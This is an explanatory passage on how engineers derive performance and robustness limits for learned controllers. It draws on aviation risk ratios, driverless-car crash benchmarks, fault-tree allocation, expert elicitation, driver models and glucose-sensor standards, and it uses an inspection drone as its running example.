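A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These events are too rare to count in test flights, so engineers simulate them. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used radar recordings of American air traffic to build statistical models of how aircraft fly when they meet. A tester can draw many encounters from these models and simulate each one twice, once with the system being tested and once without it.

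Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 encounters lead to 2,000 near collisions without the system and 300 with it, a risk ratio of 0.15. Of those 300, 240 might be near collisions the system failed to prevent, and the other 60 might be ones it caused by telling the aircraft to climb or descend. The ratio counts both kinds equally, so testers should also report the number the system caused.

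The International Civil Aviation Organization limits the risk ratio of collision-avoidance systems on airliners to 0.18 when the other aircraft has no such system, and to 0.04 when both aircraft have one and respond to it. A ratio of 0.18 means that the system removes 82% of the risk in the modelled encounters. ASTM's standard F3442, for smaller drones, sets a limit of 0.18 for encounters with aircraft that transmit their position or carry a transponder, and 0.30 for encounters with aircraft that do neither and are harder to detect. These limits also apply to learned systems, such as the neural networks that researchers have trained to replace the large lookup table in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

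An advantage of a risk ratio is that the mix of conditions comes from recorded traffic instead of the tester's choice. However, the ratio is a relative measure, so if a drone moves to airspace with ten times as many encounters of the same kind, it has ten times as many near collisions but the same ratio. The recordings may also represent some places poorly, such as the air just above a river, where radar coverage is often weak.

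The inspection drone cannot fly without a flight controller, so the usual denominator, the failure rate without the controller, makes no sense. The operator could instead use the failure rate of human pilots flying in the same simulated gusts as the learned controller. A ratio of 1 would then mean that the controller and the pilots were equally safe.

### Driverless cars and human crash rates

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. The human benchmark is the number of crashes in police reports divided by the estimated miles driven in the same areas. The count of Waymo's crashes comes from the reports that federal regulators require from companies with automated vehicles.

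In 2025, Waymo's researchers published results for 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, up to the end of January that year. They reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than expected from the human benchmark, and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The distance was too short to show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on deaths, because at the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect fewer than one death over the same distance of human driving. The company has continued to update the comparison as its mileage grows.

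The size of the benefit depends on how researchers build the human benchmark. Critics dispute whether the driving conditions are comparable, because Waymo's taxis spend more time in busy city centres than the average car does, and the company chose cities with little snow. Its researchers adjust the human rate for where in each city the taxis drive, but they cannot match every difference in weather, time of day and traffic. Critics also object that the average human rate includes drunk drivers and old cars, and would prefer to compare the taxis with a careful, sober driver.

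Under-reporting makes human drivers look safer than they are. The US road safety regulator has estimated that the police never hear of about 60% of crashes that only damage property and about a third of those that injure someone, whereas Waymo has to report even some very minor contacts. Suppose the police record 2 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and a driverless fleet has 1. The fleet appears to have 50% fewer, but if a third of the human crashes went unreported, the true human rate is 3 and the reduction is 67%. Any error in the estimate of under-reporting therefore causes an error in the estimated reduction.

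Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a benchmark that includes motorway driving is too strict for a taxi that stays off motorways. The 2025 comparison therefore excluded motorway driving, and its results cannot show how the taxis would perform at motorway speeds.

These results are also hard to apply to learned controllers in general. Waymo uses neural networks to perceive the road, predict what other road users will do and plan the car's movements. It has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell how often other software overrides the networks, and human staff can advise a car remotely in uncertain situations. The crash rate therefore reflects the whole service. It could support a safety target for driverless taxis, but not a limit on how much performance a network may lose in fog.

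### The allocation formula

To get such a limit, engineers can divide operation into classes of conditions. If wᵢ is the exposure weight of class i (its share of operation) and pᵢ is the failure rate in that class, the overall failure rate is their weighted sum, and it must not exceed the target T:

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ ≤ T.

Suppose that the bridge operator's records show 1 failure per 1,000 missions under human pilots, so T is 0.1%. The operator expects 5% of missions to take place in unfamiliar conditions, and tests show that the learned controller fails in 0.05% of missions in nominal conditions. All these figures are invented. The highest acceptable failure rate in unfamiliar conditions is then

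(0.1% − 0.95 × 0.05%) ÷ 0.05 = 1.05%.

If unfamiliar conditions make up 10% of missions, the limit is (0.1% − 0.90 × 0.05%) ÷ 0.10 = 0.55%. Doubling the share of missions in unfamiliar conditions nearly halves the limit.

The 1.05% limit on the failure rate can also be expressed in the robustness metrics. Success may fall from 99.95% in nominal conditions to 98.95% in unfamiliar ones, a gap of 1 percentage point and a retention ratio of 99.0%. The failure rate may therefore be 21 times as high in unfamiliar conditions, which is acceptable only because those conditions are rare and the controller almost never fails in nominal ones.

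The earlier limit of 90% success at unseen bridges now looks far too loose. If missions to those bridges made up the unfamiliar 5% and the drone failed in 10% of them, the overall failure rate would be about 0.55%, more than five times that of the human pilots. Controllers A and B would both be unacceptable on their results at the training bridges alone. A fails in 2% of missions there, 20 times the target.

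### What goes into the formula

Each number in the calculation needs its own evidence. The target is valid only if the operator's records and the threshold cover the same event. Pilots would probably report every collision, but they might not notice a drift of 0.6 m. If the records contain only collisions, the operator has to recover the drifts from stored position data or set the target for collisions alone. Pilots may also have cancelled flights on windy days, so the records may come from easier conditions than the learned controller will face.

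The record may be short as well. If the 1 in 1,000 came from 5 failures in 5,000 missions, the 95% confidence interval for the pilots' true rate would run from about 0.03% to 0.23%. At the lower end, the controller's nominal failures alone would exceed the target and leave no allowance for unfamiliar conditions. (The controller's own rate is uncertain too, and showing 1.05% with 95% confidence takes at least 284 missions without a failure.)

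Manufacturers can easily underestimate exposure weights, and they have an incentive to do so. The FAA limits this problem by publishing accepted probabilities for some weather conditions. For ordinary icing, the accepted value is 1, so a manufacturer must assume that the aircraft will encounter it. For icing from unusually large supercooled drops, it is 1 in 100 per flight hour. For conditions without an accepted value, the manufacturer must either use 1 or justify a lower number. The bridge operator could likewise treat a condition as always present until it can justify a lower probability from flight logs or weather records.

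The formula also permits terrible performance in very rare conditions. If the drone met freezing rain in 0.05% of its missions and all other missions were nominal, it could crash every time in freezing rain and still meet the target. Aviation has a rule for a similar problem, where a catastrophic condition requires two failures and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight. The FAA tells manufacturers to assume that the hidden failure has already happened, and the remaining failures must then have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The operator could likewise set a maximum failure rate for every condition in which the drone is allowed to fly, however rare, and forbid flights in all other conditions.

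With several unfamiliar conditions, many sets of limits satisfy the formula. Suppose the 5% consists of 4% at unfamiliar bridges and 1% in unusual gusts. Dividing the remaining allowance equally, as the British regulators did with their 100 failure conditions, gives limits of about 0.66% at the bridges and 2.6% in the gusts. The operator might instead divide the allowance unequally, with a stricter limit for the bridges if they stand above busy paths and a looser one for gusts if no controller can do better.

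### From the whole system to the learned component

The 1.05% limit applies to complete missions, in which a motor can fail as well as the controller. If the maker tests the controller in a simulator whose hardware never fails, the operator first has to subtract the hardware failure rate from the target. If hardware caused failures in 0.02% of missions, the controller's target would be 0.08%. If the controller itself failed in 0.05% of missions under nominal conditions, its limit in unfamiliar conditions would fall to 0.65%.

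For systems with many components, engineers make this division with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole. Dong and colleagues built one for a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables and has to keep a safe distance from them. They first asked what would happen if each flow of data in the robot were late, wrong or missing. This led them to chains of events such as a neural network misclassifying an object and the robot eventually coming too close to it. In their method, engineers put the system target at the top of the tree and try different failure rates for the components until the total is acceptable.

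Dong and colleagues estimate a learned classifier's failure rate with the same weighted sum as the allocation formula, but on a much finer scale. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the classifier fails in each cell, and weight each estimate by how often inputs from that cell occur in use. In one artificial example with 62,500 cells, the average failure rate was 0.30% unweighted and 0.49% weighted, because the classifier made most of its errors near the boundary between two classes, where inputs were also most common. The weights are correct only if the data reflect actual use, but developers often deliberately collect equal numbers of common and rare cases for training.

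In the same work, Dong and colleagues trained a small ground vehicle's sign-recognition network to resist adversarial changes to its images. The training lowered the network's average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. They conclude that such training can make a network less reliable overall if it reduces accuracy too much. A limit derived from the overall failure rate would reflect the lost accuracy.

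Pai derives requirements for a neural network from a target for the system around it. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The network looks for the sign in 12 successive camera images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. Because the pilots are also watching for signs, the safety assessment treats a failed warning as minor. A fault tree then gives the learned component a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

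If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the probability that it misses at least 7 of 12 is

Σ from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This probability reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124, which Pai sets as the largest acceptable generalisation error. For tests, he chooses a stricter requirement of at most 0.1. The network may therefore miss a sign in one image out of ten, even though the system may miss only one sign in 5,000.

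This result depends on how many detections the system needs to confirm a sign. The network could miss up to about 17.7% of images if 5 detections were enough, but only about 8.7% if 7 were required. A designer could make a weak network acceptable by requiring fewer detections, but this would also cause more false alarms. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes his requirements too optimistic.

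The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. Successive images of a sign look much alike, and a frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image. If a sign is so faded that the network misses it once, the network will probably miss it in most of the 12 images. In the extreme case, the network detects each sign in either all the images or none. A miss rate of 0.1 per image would then mean missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai recognises that the images are not independent. He uses the assumption only to set requirements, and says that testers must verify them on realistic sequences of images. Such tests could reveal the problem with faded signs if testers check the limit for whole taxi operations as well as the one for single images.

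Pai does not set a limit for robustness, but he proposes dividing the permitted error of 0.124 into one part for failures under disturbed inputs and another for the rest. This allocation has to use whole operations, or whole missions for the drone, because conditions often persist from one moment to the next. Suppose that rain affects 5% of taxi operations and the network misses 10% of images in dry weather. With exposure weights applied to single images, the allocation formula would allow the network to miss 58% of images in rain. But rain affects all 12 images in a sequence, so the system would miss about 61% of the signs it passed in rain. That is about 3% of all signs, roughly 150 times the limit.

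### When the record is a poor guide

Some tasks have no usable record. Dong and colleagues wanted to base the underwater robot's target on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but they warn that the data may be lacking and urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting it. Without a record, a regulator can borrow a figure from a similar technology. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to apply the 10⁻⁹ limit used for airliners to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities. However, the accident record behind that limit does not come from these aircraft, and they may not have 100 catastrophic failure conditions.

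In other cases, a record exists, but the failure rate it shows was never acceptable. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. Driverless cars exactly as safe as the average driver would satisfy the principle of being no worse than the existing system, but if they replaced all human driving, the deaths would continue at the same rate. Dong and colleagues point to studies of stricter targets, up to a hundred times safer than human drivers. They also describe a principle from British law that the remaining risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Under that principle, the bridge operator could not settle for 1 failure per 1,000 missions if closing a footpath during flights would prevent most injuries at little cost.

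A very strict target can do harm if it keeps a worse system in use. If human pilots fail in 0.1% of missions and a learned controller fails in 0.08%, rejecting the controller because it misses a target of 0.01% means more failures in the meantime. The historical rate is therefore useful as a minimum standard even when it is a poor final goal. The number of failures also depends on how much people use the new system. If learned control makes flights so cheap that the operator flies ten times as many missions, an equal failure rate means ten times as many failures.

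The hardest problem is that learned systems can fail in ways that the record does not contain. Human pilots make different mistakes on different days, so their failures tend to be spread out, but drones that run the same network share the same weaknesses. If low sun behind a steel truss confuses one drone, it may confuse all of them, and every failure in a year could happen at two or three bridges within the same week. The overall rate could still be 1 in 1,000, while the people who use those bridges face a much higher risk than before. An operator can reduce this risk by applying the limit to each type of bridge separately, but only for types that someone has thought to distinguish.

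## Expert judgement: limits from what pilots, drivers and clinicians tolerate

The bridge operator can count collisions in its flight records, but the records do not show how far a drone may drift before a flight should count as a failure. Pilots and bridge inspectors are better placed to judge that than the people who trained the controller. They can also say how severe each kind of failure is and how much margin they want between normal operation and failure.

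Some of these judgements are estimates of fact, such as how fast a gust pushes a drone sideways, which an operator could check with a test flight. Others are preferences, such as how much collision risk to accept for a sharper photograph, and these have no true value to check against.

### Structured elicitation

The easiest way to get a limit is to ask one experienced engineer. But if the engineer answers "half a metre", the operator does not know how sure the engineer is or whether a colleague would have said one metre. Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting estimates from several experts and checking how reliable they are.

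The experts first answer separately, so that the most senior person does not set the number for everyone. Each gives a best guess and a range. For example, the operator could ask five pilots how fast the drone will be drifting sideways when its pilot notices a gust, in the strongest wind the manual permits. Each pilot would name a middle value, a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is lower, and a high value with a 5% chance that it is higher. The pilots may then compare their reasons and revise their answers in private.

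The operator also asks pilots calibration questions whose answers it already knows, such as the largest drift in each of ten recorded flights. The true value should fall inside a pilot's 90% range about nine times out of ten. If a pilot's ranges contain only four of the ten values, that pilot is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated pilot would get four or fewer in only about one in 7,000 such tests.

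Finally, the operator pools the estimates. Suppose one pilot puts the chance of a drift faster than 0.6 m/s at 2% and another puts it at 10%. A simple average gives 6%. If the first pilot did better on the calibration questions and gets three times the weight, the result is 4%. The best-known weighting scheme, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, multiplies a score for calibration by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration is very poor. Researchers still disagree about how much such weighting improves on a simple average.

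### The Cooper-Harper scale

Test pilots have used numerical scales to rate aircraft since the 1950s. *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969) set out the version that became standard.

Before the flight, the engineers and the pilot agree on the task, the conditions and the precision that the task requires. Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Handling Qualities* recommends two measurable standards, a desirable one for satisfactory performance and an acceptable one for performance that is only marginally adequate. For a pilot who flies the inspection drone by hand, these might be staying within 0.25 m and within 0.5 m of the path. The pilot flies the task and then answers up to three questions:

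1. Is the aircraft controllable? If the pilot would lose control during some part of the required operation, the rating is 10.
2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9, depending on how hard it is to keep control.
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If it is, the rating is 1, 2 or 3.

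The rating within each group depends mainly on compensation, the extra effort and attention a pilot needs to make up for the aircraft's deficiencies. A rating of 4 means the pilot can achieve the desired performance with moderate compensation. At 5, even adequate performance takes considerable compensation, and at 6 it takes extensive compensation. A pilot who could keep the drone within 0.5 m in a strong wind, but only with considerable effort, would give it a 5.

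Cooper and Harper argued that measured precision cannot replace the pilot's opinion, because pilots adapt. A pilot can achieve much the same precision with very different aircraft, but has less capacity left for other duties when the aircraft is poor. Measuring only drift can miss a similar problem in a learned controller. The drone might hold its path in a strong wind while its motors run close to full thrust, which would leave little for the next gust. The operator could therefore set a limit on thrust as well as on drift.

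The scale is less useful for a controller that flies alone, because there is no pilot workload to rate. It applies directly when the learned controller assists a pilot, or when a pilot has to take over from it.

### From pilot ratings to flying-quality levels

Curry and Matthews (1965), in *Suggested Requirements for V/STOL Flying Qualities*, proposed a pilot rating system for requirements on aircraft that need little or no runway. They reasoned that the pilot determines the ultimate measures of handling. American military specifications later defined three levels of flying quality, which GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, reproduces. Engineers usually match them to pilot ratings as follows:

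| Level | Meaning | Cooper-Harper rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clearly adequate for the phase of flight | up to 3½ |
| 2 | adequate, but with more work for the pilot or a less effective mission | 3½ to 6½ |
| 3 | safely controllable, but with excessive workload or an inadequate mission | 6½ to 9½ |

To turn these ratings into a requirement that a designer can calculate, researchers vary one property of an aircraft, such as its damping ratio, and ask pilots to rate each version. The damping ratio describes how quickly the nose stops swinging up and down after a disturbance. The researchers plot the ratings against the damping ratio and find the values at which the ratings cross 3½ and 6½. For flight that involves rapid manoeuvring or precise tracking, the specification MIL-F-8785C sets minimum damping ratios of 0.35 for Level 1, 0.25 for Level 2 and 0.15 for Level 3. *Background Information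 and User Guide for MIL-F-8785C, Military Specification* (Moorhouse and Woodcock, 1982) explains the revisions to the specification and presents the supporting data.

The specifications also limit how far an aircraft's handling may degrade outside normal conditions. According to another GlobalSpec entry, a flight control system in its normal state must provide Level 1 in the operational envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes that the mission needs, and Level 2 in the wider service envelope. Within the operational envelope, MIL-F-8785C allows equipment failures to reduce the aircraft to Level 2 in fewer than one flight in 100 and to Level 3 in fewer than one in 10,000. A learned controller needs the same kind of limit, stating how far performance may fall, under which conditions and how often.

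Two of Cooper and Harper's warnings apply to anyone who copies this method. Researchers normally derive a requirement for one property while all the others are satisfactory, so the requirement may be too lenient for an aircraft with several poor properties. The ratings also only give an order, so the step from 3 to 4 need not be as large as the step from 6 to 7. If three pilots rate an aircraft 3, 3 and 7, the average is 4.3, which would indicate tolerable handling even though one pilot could not achieve adequate performance.

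### The 6 dB and 45 degree margins

The customary stability margins also became military requirements. In 1975, the American specification for flight control systems, MIL-F-9490D, set minimum margins of 6 dB in gain and 45 degrees in phase for most motions of the rigid airframe at normal operating speeds. At the highest speed the design permits, it required only 4.5 dB and 30 degrees.

Engineers chose 6 dB and 45 degrees as round numbers that had worked well, rather than calculating a margin for each aircraft. No known law puts the limit of safety at 45 degrees rather than 43. An engineer could still defend 6 dB, a factor of two in the strength of the feedback, by listing what might strengthen it, such as an error in the wind tunnel data, a higher airspeed and a lighter load. If each added 25% and all three occurred together, the feedback would be 1.95 times as strong, just within the margin.

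Rocket engineers use a different phase margin. In a 2022 technical bulletin, NASA gave a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 30 degrees as current best practice for launch vehicles, before any allowance for variation in the vehicle's parameters. NASA also recommended how to treat rockets that fall short because their structure bends or their propellant sloshes, so these margins are defaults that engineers can depart from if they give reasons.

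The 6 dB margin suggests that, for the inspection drone, a test multiplying every command by a growing factor could stop at a factor of 2. However, the experience behind that margin is mostly with hand-designed controllers, so it is weaker support for a limit on a neural network.

### The competent and careful driver

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways without constant supervision by a driver. The text in the legal database Lexploria requires a gap to the car in front of at least 1.2 seconds (6.7 m) at 20 km/h and 1.6 seconds (26.7 m) at 60 km/h. In some situations without a specific rule, the system has to do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

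An annex gives a simple model of this driver. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver notices the risk once the centre of that car is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, which is close to an emergency stop on a dry road. If the modelled driver avoids a crash, the cut-in counts as preventable, and the automated system has to avoid the crash too. Otherwise, the system only has to make the crash less severe.

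Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car in the next lane, at 40 km/h, starts to move across. The gap shrinks by 6.4 m before the modelled driver brakes, and by another 3.6 m before the two speeds match. In this simple case, a collision is preventable if the cut-in begins 12 m ahead but not if it begins 8 m ahead.

The original regulation also contains a formula for cut-ins by slower cars that hold their speed. The automated car has to avoid a crash if the time to collision is longer than

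v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. The tester measures this time when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking, and the sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. For a difference of 20 km/h, the formula gives 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 m. Another 4.0 m would close during the 0.72 seconds of visible movement. The total of 8.5 m is not far from the 10 m that the modelled driver needs.

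This approach bases the limit on what a careful person could have prevented, which avoids setting an arbitrary success rate. The bridge operator could likewise require the learned controller to handle every simulated gust that a competent pilot can handle, instead of only matching the pilots' overall failure rate. The operator would still have to define a competent pilot, and a wrong definition would make every limit derived from it wrong.

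Tests of the regulation's driver models have revealed such errors. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* compared the two models now in the annex with real drivers in 38 near-crashes, taken from an American study that recorded everyday driving. Simulations put each model in the place of each driver. Both models behaved rather differently from the drivers. One generally braked later and crashed in three of the 38 cases. All the real drivers had avoided a crash, so the sample leaves out people who reacted too late, and even a fair model of average drivers might crash in a few of these cases. But a competent and careful driver should do better than average, and a system that only matched the late-braking model could crash where ordinary drivers did not.

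The first model also either does nothing or brakes fully, whereas many careful drivers slow down a little when the car beside them looks ready to move into their lane. A limit based on that model does not account for this caution.

A later UN regulation covers automated driving systems in general. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the responsible UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. It requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to present a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July. The regulation, provisionally number 185, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.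 A parallel global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, requires virtual, track and road tests and monitoring after deployment.

### Glucose targets and the accuracy of sensors

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood glucose down, but too much insulin can lower it so far that they lose consciousness. Many now use a sensor under the skin, a pump and a controller that adjusts the dose every few minutes.

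In 2019, an international panel of specialists agreed on targets for how much time glucose should spend in certain ranges. For most adults with diabetes, it should be between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) for more than 70% of the time, below 70 for less than 4% (about an hour a day), and below 54 for less than 1% (about a quarter of an hour). For older people and others at high risk, the panel accepted more high glucose to reduce dangerous lows. It lowered the target for time in range to 50% and the limit on time below 70 to 1%.

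These targets are better supported than a typical round number. Studies had linked time in range to an older blood test that predicts damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and 70% in range corresponds roughly to the test's usual goal. Experts still had to decide how much damage and how many episodes of low blood sugar were acceptable.

Sensors have stricter and more detailed limits. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets out the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration for sensors that can pass their readings to insulin controllers. Manufacturers have to compare the readings with laboratory measurements of blood glucose. The lower 95% confidence bound on the share of sufficiently accurate readings must exceed these values in adults:

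| Sensor reading | Within ±15 mg/dL or ±15% | Within ±40 mg/dL or ±40% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL (error in mg/dL) | 85% | 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL (error in %) | 70% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL (error in %) | 80% | 99% |

Over the whole measuring range, the bound for errors of up to 20% must exceed 87%. Because the rule applies to the bound, whether a sensor passes depends partly on the size of the study. If the readings were independent and 176 out of 200 low readings (88%) were accurate enough, the bound would be about 84% and the sensor would fail. With 1,760 out of 2,000, also 88%, the bound would be about 87% and the sensor would pass.

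The agency thus allows small errors fairly often and large ones very rarely. It allows no reading below 70 mg/dL when the blood value is above 180, and none above 180 when the blood value is below 70. These two rules have no confidence level, so a manufacturer that collects more readings has more chances to fail. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising faster than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is actually falling faster than 2, and the same limit applies in reverse. A controller that received a falsely rising reading might add insulin when the patient needed less.

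This is one of the few published thresholds that state the event, the metric, the test conditions, the limit and the confidence. But the FDA is much vaguer about perturbations. When medicines or other substances that can disturb the sensor are present, performance only has to be "clinically acceptable". The FDA also does not explain in the order how it chose its percentages. It wrote the rules in response to Dexcom's request to classify a single sensor, the G6, so that sensor's performance may have influenced them.

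### Trials of neural networks that dose insulin

In 2024, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia published a trial of an insulin controller based on a neural network. They had trained the network to imitate an existing controller that uses a mathematical model to predict glucose. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel. Each participant used one controller per session, in random order, so differences between people could not favour either controller.

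Glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original controller. It was below 70 mg/dL 2.0% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original. When the two controllers received identical inputs, their recommendations differed by 0.031 units of insulin per hour on average. There were no serious adverse events.

Whether a loss of one percentage point is acceptable depends on the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss that clinicians would accept from a new treatment. The 2019 panel considered a five-point increase in time in range clinically meaningful, so five points is one possible margin. The network's average loss was well inside it. But to show non-inferiority, the whole confidence interval has to lie inside the margin. Data from 15 people over 20 hours also provide little evidence about rare conditions such as a fever or a blocked tube.

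The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a later trial by Pryor and colleagues. Six adults, living at home as usual, used their normal automated systems for one week and AIDANET, a controller with a very small neural network, for another. In a comparison, 99% of the network's small doses differed by less than 0.0317 units from those of the algorithm it replaced, and none differed when glucose was below 70. If the controller gave a dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% would still be about three doses a day, and the 99% figure sets no upper limit on how much those could differ.

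When participants did not announce their meals to AIDANET, their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time, slightly short of the consensus target. It was below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time, well within the target for low glucose. Their average glucose was 161 mg/dL, compared with 168 mg/dL on their usual systems. The controller would therefore be rejected if the targets were applied strictly, but favoured if it were compared with the participants' existing treatment. With only six participants, neither conclusion would be secure.

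### Image changes that people tolerate

The limits so far apply to performance, but experts and ordinary people can also help set the size of the perturbation a system must withstand. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect a program's.

Researchers recruited about 2,000 people online, showed them photographs for 0.2 seconds each, and asked whether each one contained a car. They had altered some of the photographs in one of eight ways, including artificial frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. Each kind of alteration had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image.

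Hu and colleagues used a formula based on measures of image quality to score each altered image from 0, for no visible damage, towards 1. They then grouped the images by score and found the score at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. It was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for blur and 0.48 for random changes in colour. They also found the score at which people stopped giving the same answers, right or wrong, as they had for the originals. For changes in contrast, accuracy held until 0.77, but consistency only until 0.28.

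The researchers then tested 13 image-recognition networks within these ranges. None met the requirements with 95% confidence, partly because of the test itself. For example, ResNet50 was right on 99.53% of the original images and 99.08% of the noisy ones. The requirement allowed no loss of accuracy, and the uncertainty was so large that a network had to do about one point better on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. That is hardly possible for a network that already gets 99.5% of the clean ones right. A larger test would reduce the uncertainty.

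The limits also depend on which images the experiment uses and how many people take part. For frost, the limit was 0.84 with sharp photographs but 0.61 with tiny, blurred ones. With more participants, smaller drops in their accuracy would become statistically significant, so the permitted range could shrink even though human vision had not changed.

The method can transfer to control if people can do the same task under the same perturbation. Pilots could fly the inspection drone in a simulator using only its camera image, while the tester adds more and more fog. The thickest fog in which they still fly as accurately as in clear air would set the range for the learned controller.

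Other parts of the method do not apply to controllers. Misjudging one photograph does not affect the next, but a wrong command moves the drone and changes what its sensors record afterwards. Small errors may build up, or the controller may correct them, so testers have to run complete missions. Human tolerance is also a poor guide to faults that people cannot handle themselves. A four-rotor drone needs corrections much faster than a pilot can make them, so pilots depend on stabilising software. Testing how well they cope with a weak motor would partly test that software.

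### Where the drone's 0.5 m would come from

The operator could justify the drone's 0.5 m limit by working backwards from a collision. Suppose that the planned path keeps the centre of the drone 2 m from the bridge and that a pilot watches each flight, ready to take over. The operator subtracts everything the pilot needs in order to prevent a collision (all figures are invented):

- 0.4 m for the distance from the drone's centre to its rotor tips
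- 0.6 m for the drift while the pilot notices and reacts, at 0.6 m/s for one second
- 0.2 m to stop the drift
- 0.3 m for errors in the position signal

This leaves 0.5 m, the largest drift from which the pilot can still save the drone. The operator can measure the drone's size and test the pilots' reaction time in a simulator. The drift speed could come from flight logs or, if there are too few, from the structured elicitation described above. If the pilots needed 1.5 seconds to react, the limit would be only 0.2 m.

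The calculation also shows when the limit stops being valid. If nobody supervises the flights, there is no pilot reaction to allow for, and the operator needs another basis for the limit, such as the quality of the photographs or the distance the controller needs to recover. If inspectors want the drone to fly 1.5 m from the bridge for closer pictures, there is no room left for drift, and the operator has to slow the drone, improve its position signal or refuse the request.

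### Disagreement, overconfidence and who bears the risk

Experts may disagree because the question they were asked is unclear. Cooper and Harper usually traced large differences between pilots to a poorly defined test. In one evaluation, an airline pilot rated some aircraft 5 and 6 for landing, meaning they were acceptable, but later remarked that his airline would not accept anything worse than 4½. He had rated the aircraft as a pilot and then spoken for the airline's management. An average of the two opinions would have represented neither, so the operator should find out what each expert is judging, and from whose point of view, before pooling the answers.

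Experts who agree can still be wrong, because they may all be overconfident. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answers to factual questions. More than a third of the right answers fell outside the ranges, and about a fifth still did after the students got feedback. Experts tend to do better on events they see every day, but serious failures are rare, and few drone pilots have experienced enough collisions to judge how likely one is. Calibration questions about ordinary drift would not show how well pilots judge the chance of a collision.

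Experts also tend to start from the systems they know. A driver model that needs 1.15 seconds to begin braking describes a person reasonably well, but an automated car can react sooner, so a limit based on the model would accept a car that is needlessly slow. Familiarity can also make a limit too strict. Pilots might insist that a learned controller fly smoothly because good pilots do, even though constant small corrections might keep the drone closer to its path.

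Many experts do not bear the risk they judge. Test pilots have a strong reason to be careful because they are on board, but a drone pilot stands on the riverbank while other people walk under the bridge. Similarly, a patient who lives alone may fear low blood glucose at night far more than the damage high glucose might do in twenty years, while their clinician may worry more about the long-term damage. Calibration scores cannot settle such differences, because neither person is mistaken about a fact. For questions of preference, the operator should also ask people who use the footpath, and should not give their answers less weight because they know little about drones.

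## Stress tests: experiments that find where a controller fails

To find out how strong a gust a particular learned controller can survive, a tester has to make conditions worse until the controller fails. Flight records and pilots' opinions are not enough to establish this limit. Testers mostly run these stress tests in simulators, because each failure on real hardware may destroy a drone.

The design of a stress test determines what its result means:

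| Design | What the tester does | What the result estimates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | raises one perturbation in steps | failure rate at each strength, and the break point | the effect of combinations |
| Grid | runs every combination of a few values of several conditions | which combinations fail | how often each combination occurs in use |
| Search | lets an algorithm look for conditions that cause failure | examples of failures | how often failures occur, and whether there are others |
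| Importance sampling | tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then corrects for it | overall failure rate | failures in conditions it hardly sampled |

### Sweeps of one perturbation

In a sweep, the tester increases the strength of one perturbation in steps, holding everything else constant, and runs many trials at each step. Plotting performance against perturbation strength gives a degradation curve, which shows the break point.

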